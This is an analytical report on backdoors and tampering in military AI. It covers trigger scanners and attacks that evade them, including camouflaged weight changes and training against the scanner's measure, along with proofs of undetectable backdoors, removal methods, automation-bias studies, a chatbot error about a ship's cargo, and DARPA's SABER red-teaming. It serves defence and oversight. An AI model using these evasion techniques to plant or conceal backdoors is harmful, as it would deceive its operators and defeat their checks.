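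The method then scores each candidate trigger. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. It also makes the output much more predictable. The search is easier because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but 13 clean models are a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them.

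When few models have backdoors, most of the models a scanner flags can be clean, even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an army scans 1,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, and the scanner catches 88% of those but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It will flag about nine backdoored models and 50 clean ones. Microsoft's approach has an advantage because it produces a list of possible triggers that staff can test. A trigger that works is much better evidence of a backdoor than a suspicion score.

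The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says the scanner has more difficulty with varied responses, such as insecure computer code. An enemy who wanted to distort intelligence summaries would need varied responses, because every summary is different. Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that handle images as well as text. The scanner also needs the model's files, so an army that uses a commercial model over a network connection can't scan it.

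Other methods may find only phrases related to a trigger, not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that misbehaves when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor, so an investigator would have a useful clue but no proof that the backdoor exists.

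Khilar's scanner checks a suspect model without running it. It compares the model with the published base model it was adapted from and identifies the tokens that the changes affect unusually strongly. It needs about five clean adaptations of the same base model to establish what is usual. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. With a correction for differences in training, the scanner flagged none of six clean models.

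Khilar then attacked the scanner. One method kept the backdoor training out of the layers that the scanner reads, then made other changes to those layers as camouflage. The scanner found none of the 16 triggers hidden this way. In the eight models where the camouflage was random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. Another method trained the model to keep the scanner's measure low. The scanner missed all eight triggers, with no loss of accuracy or attack success.

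The attacks matter more than the perfect score on ordinary backdoors, because an attacker who knows which scanner a customer uses can keep adjusting a model until it passes. Known scanners will probably catch careless attackers and people who reuse published methods, but a state intelligence service would test its model against those scanners before delivery. The results come from small models and an artificial task, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

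### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Improving scanners would prevent only some of their failures, because no practical scanner can detect certain backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain models under standard cryptographic assumptions.

They consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier. An honest company returns a classifier *h*. A dishonest one returns a backdoored classifier *g* and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any input *x* and find a very similar input *x′* to which *g* gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*,

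|Pr[*D*(*g*) = "backdoored"] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = "backdoored"]| is negligible.

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A difference is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. This means no practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

Their first result applies to any classifier, but it guarantees that the backdoor stays hidden only from testers who can't read the model's parameters. The attacker adds a part that checks the input for a valid digital signature, hidden in tiny details such as the last digits of a number. If the signature is there, the model gives the attacker's answer. A tester without the signing key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, so the proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures.

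The second result applies to testers who have all the parameters and even the training data. The attacker plants a backdoor by following the normal training procedure but choosing the supposedly random starting numbers in a special way. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can find this backdoor if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of network, both built on random features, and the models that armed forces use are much more complex.

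Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended these results in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They hid backdoors in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers by making small changes to their parameters and covering the changes with random noise. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, three existing detectors averaged 0.12. The proof that the backdoors are undetectable compares the backdoored model with a clean one that has similar noise, so it wouldn't help an attacker whose customer holds a hash of the original file. The attack also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which known-answer tests might reveal if the customer knew how accurate the model should be.

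*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, for a large class of deep networks, a model with a backdoor can be so statistically similar to one without it that even unlimited computing power would not help a tester much. But the backdoor only lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs, which is not the same as being able to make the model miss a launcher on command.

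These theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, but not that all are, or that enemies are using the undetectable ones. The signature method seems poorly suited to physical objects. An attacker who controls a digital file can set its exact values, but painting a roof does not give an attacker exact control over the pixels in a satellite image.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the attacker's access also matters. If the secret rule for recognising triggers enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to install. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this.

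Kaneko's result is encouraging for defence against outsiders who can only poison data. It does not cover a supplier who writes the parameters directly or chooses the random numbers used in training. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs examples of inputs with and without the trigger, which an army might not have until after an attack.

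### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a backdoor cannot be detected, a defender can still try to make it useless. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest adding random noise to each input so that the attacker's small, precise change no longer triggers the backdoor. The defender has to know roughly how large that change could be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and adding enough noise to stop that may ruin the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

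The customer could also prevent the fault during training by supplying the random numbers used in it and requiring a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. The proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This method suits customers who only need the company's computing power, but it doesn't solve the problem if they also rely on the company's expertise to design the training.

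Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the model's parameters. Their method draws on random self-reducibility, in which the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to other, random-looking questions.

Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is always three times the input, and a backdoored model is right except when the input is 7. To find the answer for 7, the defender picks a random number, such as 20, and gives the model 27 and 20 instead. The model returns 81 and 60, and the difference is the correct answer, 21. The defender never gives the model the trigger, and the attacker can't predict which numbers the defender will use.

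The guarantee holds only if the correct answers themselves follow a suitable rule. Arithmetic has many such rules, but nobody knows a comparable one for photographs of launchers. An analyst can't work out what one image shows by combining a model's answers to two random images. The method is therefore an important theoretical reply to the 2022 theorem, but probably of little use yet for target recognition.

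Practical repair methods don't offer such guarantees. TrojAI scored each repair by taking the share of the backdoor's success that it removed and multiplying that by the share of the model's normal ability that it preserved. A perfect repair would score 1, and the best on a leaderboard for language models scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues say that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

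Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a specialised form of training that improved removal even when the trigger was unknown. With Khilar's backdoors, the attack still worked 97% of the time after every weight that the scanner read had been restored. An army with good reason to suspect a backdoor would usually be safer replacing the model with one from another supplier than trying to repair it.

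## Why users may not notice the failure

Some faults will get past every technical check. Users catch these only if the output looks wrong to them, and often it doesn't. They would soon notice a model that marks every field as a tank, but they have little reason to question one that omits a single launcher or builds a plausible report around a false fact.

### Output that looks normal

People often judge a report by how well it is written. This is a fair shortcut with a human author, because someone who has misunderstood the evidence tends to write a confused account of it. The shortcut doesn't work with a language model, which can write just as fluently when its facts are wrong. Maven's map can mislead users in a similar way, because a yellow box around a barn mistaken for a launcher looks the same as one around a real launcher.

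Confidence scores can reliably warn users about doubtful answers only if the model is well calibrated, which means that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a badly calibrated targeting model. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the experimental program performed well in perfect conditions. It first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the new data it was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence indicated 90% accuracy.

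An analyst who believed those scores would have expected about ten mistakes in every 100 answers but got about 75. Simpson blamed the errors on training with the wrong data and did not suggest that anyone had tampered with the model. His figures were a rough spoken summary, and the Air Force could calculate them only because it knew the right answers. But other models could easily have the same problem, because a fault that corrupts an answer can leave its confidence score high, as in the earlier softmax example.

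Users in the field often never learn the right answer, or learn it too late. For example, in an area with 20 launchers, a sound model might mark 18 of them and two barns, which the analyst rejects. After tampering, the model might mark only eight launchers and no barns.

| | Sound model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes the analyst sees | 20 | 8 |
| Boxes that are really launchers | 18 (90%) | 8 (100%) |
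| Launchers missed | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The analyst can calculate what percentage of the model's boxes are correct, and by that measure the model has improved. She can't count the missed launchers unless another source reports them or they open fire. She might wonder why there are so few boxes, but the enemy could have moved.

Strikes don't reliably supply the missing knowledge either. A photograph taken afterwards may show a burnt-out vehicle without showing what it had been.

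### Speed and merged steps

Checking takes time, and armed forces buy these systems to save time. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a two-week exercise near Las Vegas in 2025, in which teams matched weapons and aircraft to targets. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options would not have worked; for example, it could recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

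If an officer needs two minutes to check one option properly (an invented figure), checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the crews needed to plan by hand. To keep the time saving, the officer has to check fewer options or check each one less carefully. The officer might naturally check only the top-ranked option, but that gives the ranking more influence over the decision, and an adversary could have altered it.

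Decision support systems also merge steps that different people used to carry out. To report on a ship's cargo, for example, someone has to translate an intercepted message, match it to the right ship, interpret the cargo list, judge what the goods could be for and write the conclusion. If each of these five steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the conclusion is right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Five people doing this work can each question the step before theirs, but when a language model does all of it, the reader gets a single conclusion and can't see which step was weakest.

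### The false report about a Chinese ship

Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. Nobody has alleged tampering, and by every published account the chatbot made a mistake.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler (2026) observes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed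 analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. An experienced officer would normally take that format as a sign that an analyst had weighed the evidence.

Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

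CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* said the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so the distinction may matter less than it seems. The published accounts also don't explain what prompted the closer look. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says there is no information on which checks, if any, came before the report reached the people preparing the operation. The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN.

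The retellings differ on a detail that affects how much the analyst could have noticed. Schuler writes that the system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst feeds that mixture to the chatbot. An analyst who had gathered the material would at least have had it available, while one who only asked a question might never have read it.

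CNN's sources said errors like this one had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies and that AI was increasing the pressure to produce reports quickly. Several told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. These are impressions from a few anonymous people, and nobody has published a count of such errors.

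Human oversight worked in this case, since officials stopped the operation before anyone boarded, but it worked very late and depended on the underlying intelligence being sound. The officials could compare the report's conclusion with the evidence and see that they didn't match. If an adversary had planted a false manifest, the same closer look might have confirmed the report.

### Experiments on accepting wrong advice

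Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the user follows a wrong recommendation, as the commanders did with the ship report. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system raised no alert. Military experiments have mostly measured errors of commission.

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), asked roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, participants answered, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Whether it was right or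 wrong was random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. People with a moderate background in AI were the most easily swayed by it. After adjustment for other factors, their chance of switching peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

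These figures count every switch, including sensible ones from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure influence more than bias. The participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. To measure bias, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

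| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all counted rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all counted rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 3.9% figure understates how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, because its denominator includes rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12, and civilians more than one time in six. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for skill at the task, sex, age and attitudes to AI.

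The high rates of ignoring correct advice are probably misleading too. Kahn and colleagues describe the 516 rounds they counted as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would have produced only about 524 rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include cadets who were already right and had nothing to change because the AI agreed with them. By the same reasoning, some cadets who received wrong advice had already made that mistake, so those who started with the right answer probably gave it up somewhat more often than 8.3% of the time.

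Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI make people better judges of its advice. Their results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the cadets and civilians also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT became widely known, while the cadets answered three years later.

Several features of the experiment probably made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in a headquarters. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a Maven user sees the AI's box first. The AI was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make significantly more errors of over-reliance with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Conditions are therefore most favourable for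 an adversary who alters a trusted model so that it fails only in a few chosen cases, because users have stopped checking it after months of good answers.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been "extensively" tested (8.5% of the time) as when testing was unfinished (4.6%), while the comparable civilians barely distinguished between the two. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but a model that someone alters after its tests keeps its good reputation, so the users who pay most attention to test records could be the most exposed to tampering.

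Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission, the failure that would most help keep a launcher hidden, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice. However, real analysts usually have more than ten seconds, more than one source and colleagues to ask. The 8.3% is best read as evidence that trained people sometimes abandon a correct, checkable answer for a machine's wrong one, but it gives little indication of how often this happens at work.

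Training individuals may not help if the organisation tells them to rely on the machine. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. The units' established practice favoured the automatic settings.

### Faults that lasted in hospitals and at Anthropic

Two civilian cases provide something the experiments lack, which is a record of faults in working systems with real users. Neither involved an attack.

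*Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) investigates four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital's software used written rules, not a trained model, to send doctors reminders. A reminder to check the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug, stopped working after another system changed the drug's internal code. A reminder to test children for lead failed after someone accidentally edited its rule. The other two faults produced unwanted messages. A software upgrade set off many false alerts, and an error in an outside drug database led the system to suggest drugs such as aspirin for patients who were already taking one.

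Wright and colleagues concluded that alerts which fail to appear are particularly hard to detect. A doctor can complain about a foolish alert, but a missing one leaves nothing on the screen to prompt a complaint. They also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' computer systems, and 93% of those who replied had experienced at least one malfunction. Two-thirds had them at least once a year. If a vision model stopped marking one kind of vehicle, its users would likewise have no incorrect mark on the screen to alert them.

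Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and early September. The first sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, an error in how software translated the model's calculations for a particular kind of chip, sometimes caused the system to discard the most probable next word.

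Many users noticed that something was wrong, and their complaints helped Anthropic find the faults. But at first the company had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

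None of these faults changed the stored parameters, so comparing the model file with an approved copy would not have revealed them. The company had many users, who could complain in public. A classified system used by a few dozen analysts would generate far fewer complaints, and an analyst who received one odd summary would probably just ask again.

### Errors that users do catch

Other evidence is more favourable to users. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a test in which AI narrowed down a set of data and human analysts checked its findings. The AI alone achieved 44% precision, so more than half of what it flagged was wrong. People alone achieved about 85%, and people guided by the AI exceeded 95% and finished in about an hour instead of more than five. These figures come from an official and lack details of the images or the number of analysts, but they suggest that people can discard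 many false detections when they can see the images themselves.

Participants in the Las Vegas exercise also found the unworkable options. They knew about weapons and weather, which helped them spot errors such as a plan that ignores cloud. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps switched off Maven algorithms when they saw accuracy drop. Some users instead distrust AI too much. The War Zone mentions a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

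In these successes, the error was visible in the output, the user had independent knowledge to check it against, and errors were frequent enough to keep people alert. A collapsed model usually meets all three conditions, so an analyst who looked at a handful of images would soon stop using it.

A selective fault may meet none of them. The analysts in the precision test did well at rejecting false detections, but the test's published figures don't cover objects the AI never flagged. If the AI directs people's attention, they may be less likely to find such objects than if they searched the whole image themselves. Users are therefore a poor defence against an adversary who wants to hide something from a model, although they defend fairly well against one who wants to break it.

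Telling users to distrust the system more would not solve this, because people can also die when users reject correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### Attack or accident

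Users who notice a failure may still not know what caused it. The Air Force's missile detector failed because the scenes it analyzed were unlike its training data. An enemy could cause the same failure by deliberately changing how it arranges its missiles, and an analyst would see the same confident mistakes.

When the output contains so little evidence, people rely on what they already expect. Suppose ordinary faults cause 20 noticeable failures a year at a headquarters, and the staff expect an attack to cause one every ten years. After any single failure, they should put the chance of an attack at about 0.5% (0.1 ÷ 20.1). Then a crisis begins, and they come to believe there is a 20% chance that the enemy will make the system fail this week. Ordinary faults would still cause about 0.38 failures in an average week, so if the system now fails, the staff should put the chance of an attack at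 about 34% (0.2 ÷ 0.58).

The failure could be identical in both cases. If the staff had overestimated the danger and the true chance of an attack that week was 2%, the right answer would have been about 5%. Frightened staff can therefore convince themselves that they see an attack, and each step of their reasoning will look sound. Even in a commercial setting, Anthropic's users suspected that it was acting deliberately, and the company felt it had to state that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

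If a government treats an accident as an attack, it may retaliate against a country that did nothing. The risk is greater if leaders accept Kunertova's suggestion that some attacks on AI might warrant a harsher response. If the government treats an attack as an accident, technicians may reload the model and leave the intruder in the network. They may also miss a warning, because an enemy that disables a targeting system could be about to take military action.

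The other side has the same problem when a faulty system leads to action. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship, Beijing would have had to decide whether Washington had made a mistake or staged a provocation. Washington could have explained that a chatbot had misread a manifest, but a government that had boarded the ship on purpose could give the same excuse. The explanation would have proved little without classified evidence that the United States would be reluctant to share.

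Investigators can sometimes establish the cause of a failure later, but this can take days or weeks, and a commander with aircraft in the air has only minutes. Network logs may show an intrusion, and the positions of altered bits may suggest that someone chose them deliberately. An integrity check often can't establish whether someone tampered with the system, because accidents also cause mismatches and a backdoor already in the approved copy doesn't cause one.

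The commander can still stop relying on the output without knowing the cause. The officials who halted the boarding only had to establish that the report was wrong. The decision to retaliate does depend on the cause, but it can usually wait for the investigation.

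## What armed forces test for and require

Users miss many corrupted outputs, so a headquarters depends on others to test the model before it is used and monitor it afterwards. The US Congress has begun to demand both. But the Pentagon is still working out how to test AI against an enemy in realistic conditions, and some officials who build its AI systems don't know whether anyone will monitor those systems in use.

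### The SABER programme

The Pentagon has well-established procedures to test whether an enemy could hack a system under battlefield conditions. DARPA wrote in an invitation for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), that no comparable procedures existed for attacks on AI. Bastian (2025), the army officer who manages SABER, told bidders in slides of the same title that the Pentagon also lacked adequate tools, a suitable test ground and guidelines for certifying the testers.

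DARPA's reasoning is close to the feasibility view. In most published experiments, the attacker has the model's weights and complete control over its inputs, so DARPA treats the results as an upper limit that attacks in the field may or may not reach. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian adds that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and other parts around it.

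SABER uses a red team of contractors and government specialists to play the enemy. Separate "blue" teams supply AI systems they have already built. The red team can use physical objects, calculated attacks on the AI, hacking and electronic warfare. The rules explicitly allow it to hack into a vehicle and change its model's weights, so SABER covers parameter tampering. It may not hack the steering directly, because DARPA wants to measure only damage done through the AI. DARPA suggests, for example, poisoning the data used for retraining so that the model fails in one environment but still performs well on test ranges.

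The invitation said that the red team would get no passwords, planted backdoors or model weights in advance. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) added that the experiments would compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Usually, a white-box attacker knows everything about the model and a gray-box attacker knows part of it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and a hidden-box attacker can do neither. The comparison should show how much an army protects its model by keeping the parameters secret. Laboratory experiments suggest that secrecy gives little protection.

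The first exercise uses a self-driving ground vehicle, which the red team tries to slow down. The second uses a small helicopter-type drone, and the red team tries to make its reconnaissance or strike missions fail. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week. According to DARPA's *SABER* web page, the team will test systems that forces could deploy within one to three years.

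DARPA scores the red team with the formula

*ARTE* = 1 ÷ (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that add up to 1. A higher score means a more effective attack. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack has *P* = 0.6, *T* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.4. The weighted sum is 0.5, so the score is 2. Lowering *P* to 0.3 raises the score to 2.5, but so does lowering *C* to 0.1 while *P* stays at 0.6. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise, and the red team could achieve that partly by making its attacks cheaper.

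The formula also does not measure whether an attack stays hidden, so an attack that operators notice immediately can score as highly as one they never notice. DARPA says it will experiment with stealth separately, and those results would be more informative about silent failure than the score.

At least three companies have contracts. HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks federal contracts, lists 51 bids to DARPA and an award to BAE Systems of up to $3.9 million, running from February 2026 to January 2028. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to a notice on BidPulsar, a similar site. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks.

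If the 24-month schedule began in February, the ground exercise started around June 2026, and its first two experiments should have taken place by the end of August. No results were public by late October. Some may never be released, because parts of the work are secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

Even good results from SABER would apply only partly to a system like Maven. The programme covers discriminative AI, which interprets data such as images, so some of the lessons should apply to vision models that detect launchers. It excludes generative AI, which includes the language models that draft reports. DARPA also excludes cyber attacks on command-and-control systems and the development of defences, although the red team will tell the blue teams what it finds.

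### What American law requires

SABER is a research programme, so the duty to protect fielded systems has to come from law and policy. The main recent source is the December 2025 annual defence policy law for fiscal year 2026.

Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for all its AI, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. That put the deadline around mid-June 2026. The policy must cover security throughout a system's life and include staff training. The Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that it must address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety rules. Congress wants the policy to extend existing cybersecurity rules, roughly as supporters of the continuity view would recommend.

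Section 1513 deals with suppliers. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI*, a lawyer's guide for contractors, explains that the Pentagon must develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys and include it in its contract rules. The framework covers model weights, poisoning and tampering. It could help before the supplier delivers the model, when an army's own checks are weakest. However, AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* notes that the Pentagon must weigh the requirements' costs against their benefits. A small firm that labels images might therefore face lighter rules than a major developer, even if an enemy could infiltrate the small firm more easily.

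Section 1533 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. They want the Pentagon to fund more testing of systems that contribute to decisions about the use of force, and to do so before the framework is ready.

The law is more explicit about intelligence agencies. Under section 6602, they must "track and evaluate performance" of the AI they buy or build, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Section 6603 requires testing standards for widely available models such as ChatGPT. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says the testing policies should address common uses, including translation and object detection. The agency that runs NGA Maven probably falls under these rules, but an ordinary combat headquarters using the Maven Smart System would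 not.

### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the January 2023 version, the Pentagon's director of operational testing evaluates whether autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have met standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions. These conditions include "potential adversary action", according to the directive as quoted by the National Academies.

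Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the directive does not extend to systems that only nominate targets or propose options. The usual justification is that a person still makes the decision, but they consider this assumption flawed. The same vision model could fall under the directive when it guides a drone to a launcher, but not when it puts the launcher on a list from which an officer orders a strike. In either case, a hidden fault in the model could send a weapon to the wrong place.

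They propose extending the directive to make one named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets, and to require operators to review every such target carefully at each stage. Systems would also have to keep logs and readable records of their reasoning. These records would have helped investigators trace the false report about the Chinese ship, as long as they showed how the model actually reached its answer, so the memo suggests that contracts could require them to do so.

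NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, apply to military AI in general, so they cover decision support as well as weapons. They call for testing throughout a system's life and for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But they are broad commitments and do not specify how often anyone must test a model.

### Before fielding and afterwards

Testing before fielding can't detect later changes to a model's parameters, so forces also need to monitor models in use. The National Academies recommend testing the monitors too, by making a model fail with a simulated backdoor attack and checking whether the monitor detects the failure. This would be useful because running a monitor only on a model that works correctly gives little evidence that it can detect failures.

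In a 2021 memo on responsible AI, the Pentagon asked for verification and "real-time monitoring", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But the memo does not have the force of a department instruction.

| Rule | What it covers | Main demand | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Tests in realistic conditions | Mainly before fielding |
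| 2021 memo | Pentagon AI | Verification and monitoring | Before and after, but as guidance |
| Section 1512 | All Pentagon AI | A security policy | Throughout a system's life |
| Section 1513 | AI that the Pentagon buys | Security requirements for suppliers | Through purchase contracts |
| Section 1533 | AI models | A standard assessment framework | Depends on the framework |
| Section 6602 | AI in intelligence agencies | Tracking of performance | Mainly after fielding |
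| Section 6603 | Widely available models in intelligence agencies | Testing standards | Mainly before fielding |

The clearest legal duty to track performance therefore falls on intelligence agencies. The requirements for a combat headquarters depend largely on the policy the Pentagon writes under section 1512, since "lifecycle security" could mean hourly known-answer tests or an annual review of paperwork.

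### Whether officials follow the guidance

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets or support tactical decisions. KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the 2021 memo. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the memo. Some projects were at an early stage, and their managers may not yet have planned monitoring.

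Ten projects are a small sample. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of three in ten would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 65%. An official who answered "don't know" has probably not arranged regular tests or decided who should respond to an alarm, though someone may still monitor the system.

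The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which could help teams monitor their models, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 measures in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. A council where different parts of the department discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four of those parts told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period. The vacancies suggest that a team unsure how to monitor its model may struggle to find advice, though they don't show that any particular model went untested.

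In March 2026, the Pentagon and the office that oversees US intelligence asked companies for a shared testing system, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. The system, called Mystic Depot, would examine newly released models, run adversarial tests on them and continuously monitor their performance in difficult settings. It would also provide tests for secret and top-secret work.

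### The case for speed and the case for testing

GAO describes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as seeking to "prioritize speed" in AI development. A memo from the same month, quoted by KJZZ, promises an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". Supporters of speed can cite rivals' heavy investment in military AI, which GAO also acknowledges, and how AI already helps soldiers. During a 2026 exercise in Morocco that used Maven, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (*AI warfare is here*, 2026) about a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. "We did it in three minutes," he said. A person approved the target. If a decision takes three hours, a target such as a mobile launcher may move in that time, however carefully someone tested the software.

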